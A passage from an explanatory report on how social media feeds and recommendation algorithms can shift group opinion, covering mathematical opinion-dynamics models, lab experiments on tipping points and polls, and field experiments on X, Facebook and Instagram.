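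The push can still reach a reactive user through her friends, because the analysis assumes that only she reacts and everyone else goes on clicking as before. In the example with $s = 0.9$ and $z = 0.1$, a reactive user who started at −0.6 would end at about +0.07, while a passive user with the same starting opinion would end at +0.16. If everyone reacted, this indirect influence would weaken too. But to react, a user would first have to notice that her views had changed and suspect the feed, which is a lot to expect when the inserted posts look like any others.

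### Weak response to numbers

When a group's influence grows less than proportionally with its size ($q$ below 1), no push can make a very large population unanimous. Kitching and colleagues trace this to the social impact function, which relates a group's influence to its size.

To see why, suppose that almost everyone already holds A and a small share $b$ still dissents. The platform's posts dilute the dissenters' posts, which make up only $(1-z)b$ of each feed. Let $g$ be the social impact function. Followers of A convert to dissent at a rate of about $g((1-z)b)$, while dissenters convert back at a rate of about $b$. Dissent therefore dies out only if

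$$(1-z)\,g'(0) < 1,$$

where $g'(0)$ is the steepness of the function for very small groups. When $g(x) = x^q$ with $q$ below 1, that steepness is infinite, so no value of $z$ below 1 is large enough.

For example, in a population of 1,000 with ten dissenters, $q = 0.5$ and a platform that fills 90% of every feed, the dissenters' posts are only 0.1% of what people see. But the square root of 0.001 is about 0.03, so roughly 31 followers join them in the time it takes ten dissenters to convert back.

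This protects minorities but does little to protect a majority. The next table uses three exponents that Kitching and colleagues cite. The psychologist Bibb Latané reported 0.24 and 0.46 from experiments on social influence, and research on language dynamics suggested 1.31. The percentages come from solving Kitching and colleagues' equation for an opinion that starts at 20%.

| Exponent ($q$) | One post in twenty replaced | Two in twenty | Ten in twenty | Eighteen in twenty |
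|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 51% | 52% | 58% | 70% |
| 0.46 | 52% | 54% | 68% | 89% |
| 1.31 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With either of Latané's exponents, A ends with a majority in every column, but it would have reached 50% without a push, and only a very strong push takes it much further. With an exponent of 1.31, the threshold is about 7% of the feed, so one post in twenty doesn't stop A from shrinking, but two in twenty bring everyone over to A.

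That threshold can make a large population almost immune to the push. *Nonlinear q-voter model with inflexible zealots* (2015) examines voters who change their minds only when several others agree. When all the zealots support one party, the average time to unanimity grows either logarithmically or exponentially with population size, depending on the number of zealots and the initial split of opinion. For a population of only 100 with few zealots, Kitching and colleagues calculated that unanimity would take around $10^{50}$ rounds of updating when three others had to agree ($q = 3$).

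The claim that *no* amount of one-sided zealotry is enough when $q$ is below 1 also calls for some caution, because it depends on the power law holding for vanishingly small groups, where its slope becomes infinite. If the smallest groups had only three times the influence that their numbers suggest, the condition above would become $3(1-z) < 1$, and unanimity would become stable once the platform controlled more than two-thirds of the feed. Latané's exponents also describe how influence grows with the number of people, and it is not clear that they apply to the share of posts on a screen.

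### Ignoring distant opinions

In the best-known model of bounded confidence, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each person moves to the average of all opinions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of her own, including her own, and ignores the rest. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in the partisan voter model.) The rule can split a population into separate camps even without a push.

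Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, added a group of radicals whose opinion never changes. He spaced 50 ordinary people evenly on an opinion scale from 0 to 1 and fixed the radicals at 0.9. He then varied the number of radicals from 1 to 50 and the confidence distance from 0.01 to 0.5, and counted how many ordinary people ended up at 0.9.

For some confidence distances, the number of converts fell steadily as the group of radicals grew. For others, a small group converted nobody, a somewhat larger one suddenly converted everybody, and a still larger one converted fewer people. The same calculation applies to one charismatic leader who counts as much as several people, so it can also represent a platform that fills several places in a feed.

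For example, Ana is at 6 on the high-street scale, where 10 is firmly for closure, and her neighbour Ben is at 4. Both ignore opinions more than 2.5 points from their own. The platform posts at 8, so Ana takes the post seriously and Ben ignores it.

If the platform counts as one voice, Ana averages 4, 6 and 8 and stays at 6, while Ben averages 4 and 6 and moves to 5. After the next update, Ana is at 6.3 and Ben is at 5.5, which puts him within reach of the platform, and both eventually arrive at 8. If the platform counts as twenty voices, Ana moves to 7.7 in the first update. Ben moves to 5, but Ana is now too far away for him to listen to her. He stays at 5 permanently, because only she could have brought him within reach of the platform.

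Hegselmann's results are preliminary. He ran each combination once, from the same evenly spaced starting opinions, and he warned that this regularity might hide effects that would appear with random starting opinions. He also tried a version in which contact with radicals makes people less open-minded, and converting everyone then required a much larger initial confidence distance.

### A push that is too strong

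A sharp cutoff probably doesn't describe how people listen, because it gives the most pull to an opinion just inside the limit and none to one just outside it. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch (2004) objected to this in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme* and replaced the cutoff with a bell curve, so that influence fades gradually as opinions get further apart.

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, apply a similar curve to a platform's recommendations. In their model, a person's next opinion is

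$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda)\,u_i\,e^{-\alpha(u_i-x_i(t))^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on friends (written as $a$ in the paper), and $u_i$ is the stance of the post that the platform recommends, from −1 to +1. The platform's goal is to move everyone to +1. The sensitivity $\alpha$ determines how quickly people lose interest in posts that differ from their own view.

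Suppose the platform recommends the same stance $u$ to everybody, and $\alpha$ is 4. If $u$ is below about 0.78, the only shared opinion at which the population can settle is $u$ itself. Above 0.78, a second stable outcome appears, away from $u$. At $u = 0.9$, for example, a population that already agrees on an opinion above about 0.55 moves to 0.9, but one that starts lower ends at about 0.05. Raising the recommendation from 0.75 to 0.9 would therefore make the result much worse for the platform, unless the population started above about 0.55.

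Recommendations tailored to each person's present view avoid this trap. Grünter and colleagues derive the most effective stance for a person at $x$:

$$u^{\text{opt}} = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{x}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{x^2}{4}+\frac{1}{2\alpha}}\right\}.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the platform would show a post at 0.35 to a neutral person and a post at 0.68 to a moderate supporter at 0.5. It would show posts at +1 only to people who had already reached 0.875. The paper proves that this policy brings everyone to +1 from any starting point, and does so as fast as possible. If the platform doesn't know how sensitive people are, it can assume the highest plausible sensitivity and still succeed, though more slowly. Assuming too low a value can make the policy fail, because the posts are then too far beyond readers' current opinions.

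But in the model, rejecting a post strangely pulls a person towards neutrality instead of leaving her opinion unchanged. When a post is very far from her view, the last term of the equation falls to almost zero, which is the midpoint of the opinion scale. If she and all her friends are at −0.9, with $\lambda = 0.5$, and she completely dismisses a post at +0.9 that the platform shows her, her next opinion is −0.45.

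The "failed" push at 0.9 would thus move a population from −0.6 to +0.05, eliminating the opposition with posts that most people ignored at first. The flaw also works against the platform, because a mild supporter at 0.3 who sees the same post becomes *less* supportive when the equation gives the post a value of only 0.21. This loss of support is a product of the rule, so it is weak evidence that strong messages backfire on real people.

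A simple change to the equation removes the problem. If the bell curve multiplies the *gap* between the post and the person, the last term becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\left[x_i + (u_i-x_i)\,e^{-\alpha(u_i-x_i)^2}\right],$$

and a rejected post leaves her own contribution unchanged. The second outcome disappears. A population that shares one opinion always ends up at $u$, however strong the recommendation is, but it may take a very long time. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, posts at 0.9 need about 1,000 updates to bring people from −0.6 to the midpoint. Posts that always stay 0.35 ahead of their readers need six.

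Gradual, tailored pushing still has an advantage after the correction, but the best message for an opponent of A changes. For a person at −0.6, the original formula would select a mildly favourable post, at +0.16, while the corrected version would select one at about −0.25, which still argues against A but less firmly than she does. Someone looking for a push towards A might not recognise such a post as part of it.

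Gradual pushing, however, would work poorly on people with anchors. In the Friedkin–Johnsen example with $s = 0.5$ and two posts in twenty replaced, posts that stayed 0.35 ahead of everyone would move the average only from −0.6 to about −0.56, while posts at +1 would move it to −0.45. People with anchors respond in proportion to the gap between a post and their own opinion, so the platform moves them most with its most extreme message, whereas people with bounded confidence must be moved in small steps.

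### What to measure in real people

These models predict different responses to the same push, so experiments could in principle tell them apart.

| Model | While the push continues | After it stops | When posts are farther from the reader's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | Support keeps growing until almost everyone agrees | Support stays where it is | No prediction, because opinions are yes or no |
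| Fixed anchor | Opinion moves quickly, then levels off | Opinion returns to its starting point | People move more |
| Anchor that resets | Opinion levels off, then moves again after each reset | Opinion returns only to the latest anchor | People move more |
| Bounded confidence, with the corrected equation | People close to the message move, and distant ones hardly do | Opinion stays where it is | People move more up to a point, then less |

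Researchers would need to survey people repeatedly during the push and again months after it ended. One survey before and one after would not be enough, because slow copying and a push that levelled off in the first week can produce the same total change. The surveys during the push would help estimate openness, $s$, and the later ones would show whether people had returned to their old opinions or adopted new ones as their anchors.

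Researchers could estimate the exponent $q$ by randomly varying the number of posts for A while keeping their content the same. If eight posts in twenty persuaded fewer than twice as many people as four did, influence would be growing less than proportionally with the number of posts. Researchers would also have to record the number of posts *against* A, because the models depend on the balance between the two sides. They could test bounded confidence by randomly assigning people posts at different distances from their own views and checking whether those who saw the most distant posts kept their views, moved towards the middle or moved away.

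The Friedkin–Johnsen model has the best experimental record so far. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and the control theorist Francesco Bullo, who judged the model to be the only one whose predictions of opinion change researchers have tested in a sustained series of experiments with people. That is a reason to take anchors seriously, although Friedkin is one of the model's inventors. The record does not give the value of $s$ for political posts in a feed, or show how long an anchor survives a push that lasts for years.

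Some experiments would also have to change the feeds of whole communities and leave similar communities alone for comparison. If the Friedkin–Johnsen model is right and $s$ is 0.9, pushing everyone moves opinion about five times as far as pushing one person whose friends aren't pushed. If $s$ is 0.5, it moves opinion less than twice as far.

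## Whether one-sided exposure flips group decisions in experiments with people

Researchers can rarely change the feeds of a whole town, but they can recruit a few dozen strangers online and control everything each one learns about the others. This lets them test whether a shift spreads beyond the people who received one-sided exposure. In these experiments, such exposure did move groups, but usually left them well short of the unanimity expected if people simply copied one another. The participants were also seldom defending anything they believed.

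### A voting game with skewed polls

In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,520 people for a four-minute voting game. Each game had 24 players, split evenly between a purple and a yellow party. Players could change their voting intention at any time, and each saw a running poll of six players. If a party finished with more than 60% of the vote, its members earned four times as much as the losers. If neither party did, nobody earned anything, so players were better off giving in than ending in deadlock.

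The researchers varied which players appeared in each person's poll. In the balanced version, every poll showed three players from each party. In the skewed version, every player still appeared in the same number of polls, so neither party had more total influence, but one party's influence was distributed more effectively across the polls.

For example, 24 polls of six players have 144 places, and each party fills 72 of them. Yellow could lead in three-quarters of the polls by taking four places in each of 18. Purple would then fill the other six polls, and if purple players read those six, the party would waste its influence on people who already agreed. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party wastes its votes.

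They give each player a score,

$$a_i = \begin{cases}\Delta_i & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge 1/2,\\ -(1-\Delta_i) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the share of player $i$'s poll that comes from her own party. The difference between the two parties' average scores is the influence gap. In the example, yellow averages 0.67 and purple 0.17, which gives a gap of 0.5, the same as in the skewed games that people played.

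In other games, bots that never changed their vote took some of the places.

| What players saw | Average vote share | Games in which a party passed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% for yellow | 55% |
| Polls skewed towards one party | 57% for that party | 45% |
| Six bots placed to help one party | 53% for that party | 18% |
| Both parties' members saw mostly their own side | 51% for yellow | 15% |
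| Bots placed to help both parties | 50% for yellow | 0% |

A shift from an even split to 57% would decide most close votes. In the skewed games, the favoured party won more often than its rival. The bots raised their party's vote share but did not clearly raise its chance of winning. In simulations based on the players' behaviour, a party half the size of its rival could win a majority. The experiment did not test this with people, because its parties were always the same size.

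The skewed polls would have had no effect under plain copying, because every player appeared in the same number of polls. They could matter only if people responded disproportionately to the side that was ahead. That response resembles the case of $q$ above 1, where a small push for a minority can fail. But under the game's 60% rule, a poll showing four out of six for one side projected a win, which gave players a reason to respond this way. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how people form opinions.

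The results with bots are harder to reconcile with the claim that any push towards one side decides the outcome. Bots filled a quarter of the places, and zealots on one side should eventually convert everybody, yet most of these games ended in deadlock. Some of the human players seem to have behaved as zealots themselves. The games also lasted only four minutes, and longer ones might have ended differently.

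The skewed polls contained no extra material for either side overall. A platform could imitate them by showing one side's posts to persuadable users and the other side's posts to people who already agree with that other side.

### The committed quarter

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested a harder case, in which a minority tries to overturn something the group already agrees on. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one.

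In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other players were using it. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and most of the other players adopted the new name only in the group with the extra one.

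In the experiment, minorities of up to 21% failed, which contradicts plain copying much more directly than the voting game does. Meeting a confederate in 21% of rounds is equivalent to a nudge strength of 0.21. If people had copied whichever partner they last met, a minority of that size would have converted half the others in about three rounds.

Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a model in which each player remembers about twelve recent rounds and chooses the name that would have matched most often in them. This rule correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices.

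A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this produces a threshold near a quarter. Let $c$ be the confederates' share of the group and $f$ the share of all players using the new name. Let $g(f)$ be the chance that the new name has a majority among twelve randomly chosen partners, with half of all ties going to each name. When the numbers settle,

$$f = c + (1-c)\,g(f).$$

With $c = 0.20$, they settle at about $f = 0.21$, so the confederates convert fewer than 2% of the others. Once $c$ exceeds about 0.24, there is no such resting point, and each convert makes the next conversion more likely until nearly everyone has switched. In the paper's own simulations, the threshold is 24.3% for large populations.

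Perra and Rocha warned that people might need repeated exposure before switching, and here that need is enough to stop a modest nudge from flipping the majority. If the same rule applied to a feed, the platform would have to supply about a quarter of the posts on the disputed question. Below that level, nudging for longer would have almost no effect.

However, ten small groups aren't enough to establish a general threshold, and Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. They paid people to agree on a meaningless name. People who are emotionally attached to an existing norm could be more resistant to change, although the researchers' model suggests that a bias towards the established name would raise the threshold only slightly.

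People may also conform to a norm they no longer like. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gradually changed participants' preferences while penalising them for acting differently from others. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. A push towards one opinion could therefore change many people's private views before anyone noticed a change in public behaviour.

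### The same game with language models

Groups of AI agents have since played versions of the naming game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used groups of 24 or 48 copies of a single language model. Each copy chose between two letters after seeing a short record of its recent rounds. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

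Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found the same asymmetry with other models. In one population, 3% committed agents could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Adopting an intermediate convention first sometimes let a group reach one it could not reach directly, much as gradual recommendations work in the bounded-confidence models.

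These experiments don't replicate the human result, because a language model's preference for one letter over another may have no human counterpart. Ashery and colleagues call for tests with people. Still, the experiments raise the possibility that a threshold depends on the competing options as well as on the group. A platform might succeed with a slight push towards an idea that people find natural, but fail with a much stronger push towards one they find awkward.

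### One early vote

People in the naming game have to keep meeting the minority, but a single planted signal can also have lasting effects, at least on ratings. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a social news site where users vote comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen comments one extra vote as soon as the comments appeared, and compared them with untouched comments.

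One upvote made the next positive rating 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct a planted downvote with upvotes of their own. The effect of the upvote varied by topic. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a similar test, in which the computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger randomly upvoted, downvoted or ignored 93,019 Reddit posts. They too found that a single vote had a large effect on a post's final score.

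The votes came from different people, so the experiments don't show that anyone changed their mind. Someone may have upvoted a comment because its score drew their attention to it. A rating also includes every past vote, whereas a person can forget or reconsider. The results therefore support the idea that people copy others when rating things, but provide little evidence about whether an anchor would pull their opinions back.

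They do suggest a difference between raising and lowering posts in a feed. The site's users could see an unfair downvote and correct it, but they couldn't have done so if a recommender had moved the comment out of sight.

### A message passed on by friends

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook placed a message at the top of about 60 million adult users' feeds. It urged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, offered an "I Voted" button and showed the faces of up to six friends who had pressed the button. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, compared these users with about 613,000 who received no message and 611,000 who received one without faces.

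The researchers matched 6.3 million of the users to public voting records. The message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message. The version without faces had an estimated effect of zero, though the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect of the same size. Turnout was also 0.39 points higher among users who saw the message with faces than among those who saw the version without them.

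Bond and colleagues attributed about 60,000 extra votes to the message's direct effect and 280,000 to its spread through close friends, defined as those who interacted most on the site. The average user had about ten close friends, and each one who received the message made the user 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The other 139 friends had no detectable effect on voting.

That indirect effect looks too large to have come only from friends whom the message persuaded to vote. Many of the friends were probably going to vote anyway, and the message prompted them to press the button or mention the election. In the opinion-dynamics models, by contrast, a push spreads only after it changes somebody's opinion. The estimate is also less reliable than you might expect from such a large experiment, because chance alone produced effects of up to about 0.17 points per friend in the researchers'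 simulations.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, with about 15 million users whom they could match to voting records. This time they tested the banner at the top of the page separately from stories in the feed about friends who had voted. Together, the two raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points when the researchers adjusted for past voting. Without that adjustment, the estimate was 0.17 points and could have been due to chance.

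Each close friend who was assigned the banner raised a user's own chance of voting by 0.10 points. The feed stories had almost no such effect. This makes it harder to extrapolate from the banner to stance nudges, because inserted posts resemble the stories more than the banner. But the stories also differed from the banner in other ways, such as having no button to press, so their position in the feed may not explain the weaker effect.

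Results from both elections support the idea that people pass on a shift that began with others. They weaken Perra and Rocha's assumption that all friends have equal influence. If close friends do most of the persuading, posts from strangers may sway people less than the nudge strength implies, but a platform could compensate by selecting posts from a user's close friends.

Turnout is a favourable case for nudging, since hardly anyone campaigns against voting. James Fowler, one of the researchers, warned in Scientific American (2012) that other behaviours might not respond the same way. A platform could still change the result of a close election, without changing anyone's opinion, by showing a turnout message only to people likely to support a particular party. Bond and colleagues note that 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 presidential election.

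### When a choice signals a party

People's views on immigration or abortion often reveal something about who they are, unlike the name they choose for a face. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested how much this matters in an online experiment around the 2020 US presidential election. Each group contained only Republicans or only Democrats. Members met in random pairs, chose between two options, and earned more if their choices matched.

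Once a group had settled on an option, the researchers changed the payments for a random half of its members so that they earned more by choosing the other option, whatever their partners did. Payments for the remaining members did not change, and they still earned the most by matching their partners. If they switched too, they were responding to other people's behaviour.

In groups where the options carried the symbols @ and #, the change spread well beyond the members with new payments. Ehret and colleagues measured this spillover on a scale where zero means that the share of members choosing the new option only matched the share given new payments, and one means that everybody adopted it. The average was 0.69, or roughly 85% of a group choosing the new option.

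In the other groups, the options carried images of a triumphant Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Every Republican group settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden. After the payments changed, the average spillover was slightly negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some members with new payments gave up money to keep choosing their own candidate, and those with unchanged payments mostly kept their earlier choice. The groups remained divided, which cost members money whenever a pair failed to match.

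This supports models in which people have a lasting preference for one side, such as the partisan voter model, over models in which everyone is equally willing to switch. It also casts doubt on the Friedkin–Johnsen model's prediction that a push has more effect when it also reaches a user's friends. On a question tied to party identity, a platform might have to persuade each user directly.

However, the images were an extreme test, because choosing a picture of the rival party's victorious candidate is more disloyal than accepting one argument about taxes or housing. Each group also contained members of only one party, so the experiment can't show what happens when partisans from both sides mix.

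Many disputes begin without a party label. Ana's neighbours, for example, may have no reason to link either side of the high-street question to a political party. Support for closure could then spread as support did when people chose between @ and #, until a party took a position and opponents began to treat closure as the other side's cause.

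## How far real feeds have moved political opinions

Participants in laboratory games usually have little attachment to their choices. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues instead tested opinions that people already held, by changing the feeds of Americans who used X. Switching the algorithm on moved these users' opinions on current issues a few points to the right, but switching it off had almost no effect.

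### How the X experiment worked

X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited people who said they used X at least several times a month, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and taking a second survey, on average seven weeks after the first.

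Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second, so about 18% dropped out. The dropout rate was almost the same for both feeds, though slightly higher among people who had to change their usual setting. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the results and concluded that it did not explain them.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, and 89% of them were on the assigned one. The extension also saved the first 100 posts that each person would have seen in each feed, for a total of about 270,000 posts per feed. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to label the posts.

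| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Adjusted difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

Even in the algorithmic feed, liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, probably because 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. The algorithm promoted posts from liberal and conservative activists by similar amounts. Its largest effect on the feed's political content was to replace posts from news organisations with posts from activists.

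These figures allow a rough estimate of the nudge strength, which is not in the paper. Conservative posts made up 31.3% of political posts in the chronological feed, and the algorithm raised that share by 2.5 points. Replacing a share $z$ of the political posts with conservative ones would have the same effect if

$$z\,(1-0.313) = 0.025,$$

which gives $z \approx 0.036$, or about one political post in 27. That is weaker than any push in Perra and Rocha's main runs. But the estimate treats all conservative posts as equally persuasive, and an activist's post may well persuade more people than a news report does.

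### What happened to opinions

Participants had different feed settings before the study, so the random assignment made it possible to measure both the effect of turning the algorithm on, among people who normally used the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off, among people who normally used the algorithmic feed.

| Usual feed | Feed during the experiment | Participants | Republican issues as a share of priorities | Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | Hold a negative view of Zelensky |
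|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 points. (Slightly fewer people answered that question.)

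The 4.7-point rise in Republican priorities refers to the average share of each person's priorities that went to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, not to a share of people. Each person's score was a multiple of one third, so the rise is roughly what you would see if one person in seven had replaced one of their three priorities with one of these issues.

The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 s.d. in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Their combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation did not move detectably. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party identity may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

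Switching the algorithm off changed each of the three opinions in the table by a point or less, and the index by a statistically insignificant 0.017 s.d. About three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment as in the other, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

### Why switching off did so little

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following afterwards. Conservative accounts' share of posts in the *chronological* feed was 60% higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among people who had never switched. The difference was 9 percentage points, though the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5. The 9-point estimate is larger than the 2.9 points that the algorithm added directly.

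This would also help explain why quitting a platform can have effects that changing its feed does not, since people who quit lose both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) offers more direct evidence that the accounts people follow affect their political opinions. In a field experiment during the 2024 US election campaign, researchers used paid quizzes to get young Americans to start following progressive-minded video creators. The paper reports that participants' policy attitudes moved to the left. A comparison group followed non-political creators, so more time on social media is unlikely to fully explain the shift.

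The X experiment did not randomise whom people followed. The feeds of those who switched the algorithm off contained noticeably more news and fewer posts from liberal activists, but their opinions did not change. People may keep an opinion once they have formed it, whatever happens to the feed.

In models with a fixed anchor, opinions should return to their starting point after a push ends. Here they didn't, which would count against a fixed anchor if the push had ended. But if the followed accounts kept up the push, an anchored user would have had no reason to drift back.

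### How much weight the result can bear

The effect of switching the algorithm on was estimated from 1,206 people, and the confidence intervals are wide. The rise in hostility to the Trump investigations could be from 0.8 to 10.2 points, and the rise in Republican priorities from 0.7 to 8.7. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

The researchers also did not assign people's starting feeds. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately switched to it. They were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Weighting the two groups to match on such traits did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But people who insist on controlling their feed may react differently to losing that control, and a survey of age and education would not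 detect this.

The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to compare these groups reliably. If the pattern is real, the feed mostly persuaded people who were already open to conservative arguments. This fits Ehret and colleagues' finding that a change stops spreading when it requires people to side with the rival party.

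The experiment also covers only regular users of one platform during one summer, less than a year after Elon Musk bought it. X could have changed its algorithm during those seven weeks without telling anyone. The algorithm favoured one side, whether or not anyone at X intended it to, and one that favoured both sides equally might produce no net shift.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger, earlier experiment, run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers moved a random group of consenting users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months and compared them with users who kept the default. The sample was about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to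 Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess teaches.

The change of feed had large effects on what people saw and did. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. The researchers had predicted a fall in issue polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

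Some participants replaced the lost time with other algorithmic feeds. Joshua Tucker, one of the study's leaders, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that people given a chronological feed on Facebook began using Instagram more, and those given one on Instagram began using TikTok more.

The Meta and X results don't contradict each other. Guess and colleagues tested only switching the algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on political attitudes on X either. Nobody in the Meta experiment was new to the algorithm, so it could not show how the algorithm had affected people when they first encountered it. Its main outcomes were also about polarisation, which can stay the same while everyone's opinions move in one direction.

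Other experiments that removed or reduced some kinds of content also found little effect. In another of the Meta studies, reducing posts from like-minded sources on Facebook did not change attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political adverts for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect in a sample of more than 60,000 users. Most of the presidential adverts had been aimed at a party's own supporters, so few were likely to change anyone's mind. A later result from the 2020 collaboration was that removing sources that repeatedly post falsehoods had no measurable effect on beliefs, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Most users had seen very little of that material before it was removed.

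All of these experiments changed feeds that people had already been using for years. They are good evidence that a platform can't quickly undo its influence by changing the feed back, but much weaker evidence that it never had any influence.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The Meta experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that time, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The users who kept the default feed therefore saw an unusual version of it for much of the experiment.

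In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate Meta data on views of news links and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. They argued that this drop could account for a considerable part of the study's finding that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

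A rough calculation, which is not in either paper, shows how much the emergency changes could have affected the comparison. Suppose that they caused the entire 24% drop and did not affect the chronological feed. If they had applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. But the drop began around 3 November and covered only about 51 of the 91 days, so the corrected figure is closer to 32%. This is approximate, partly because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. On these assumptions, the ordinary algorithm still did better than the chronological feed, but by less than readers of the original paper would have thought.

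Guess and colleagues stood by their overall conclusions. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Thorp published an editorial about the criticism but thought no correction was warranted, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

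Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but could not veto publication. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the outside researchers as fully independent and unpaid by the company. The main concern is that Meta controlled the feed used as the baseline. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company under study could adjust its algorithm to look better, though they don't show that Meta did so.

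The criticism is weaker against the finding that attitudes did not change. If the emergency changes widened the gap in untrustworthy content, as Bagchi and colleagues suggest, opinions stayed the same even though the feeds differed more than usual in this respect. But the changes may also have toned down the default feed in other ways, which would have made it more like the chronological one and hidden an effect. Without a record of what each of the 63 changes did and when, outsiders can't tell which of these mattered more.

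### What a five-point shift can flip

No opinion in the X experiment became a majority view. Hostility to the Trump investigations rose from about one person in five to one in four, and negative views of Zelensky reached only 41%. A five-point shift turns a minority opinion into a majority one only if it starts above 45%.

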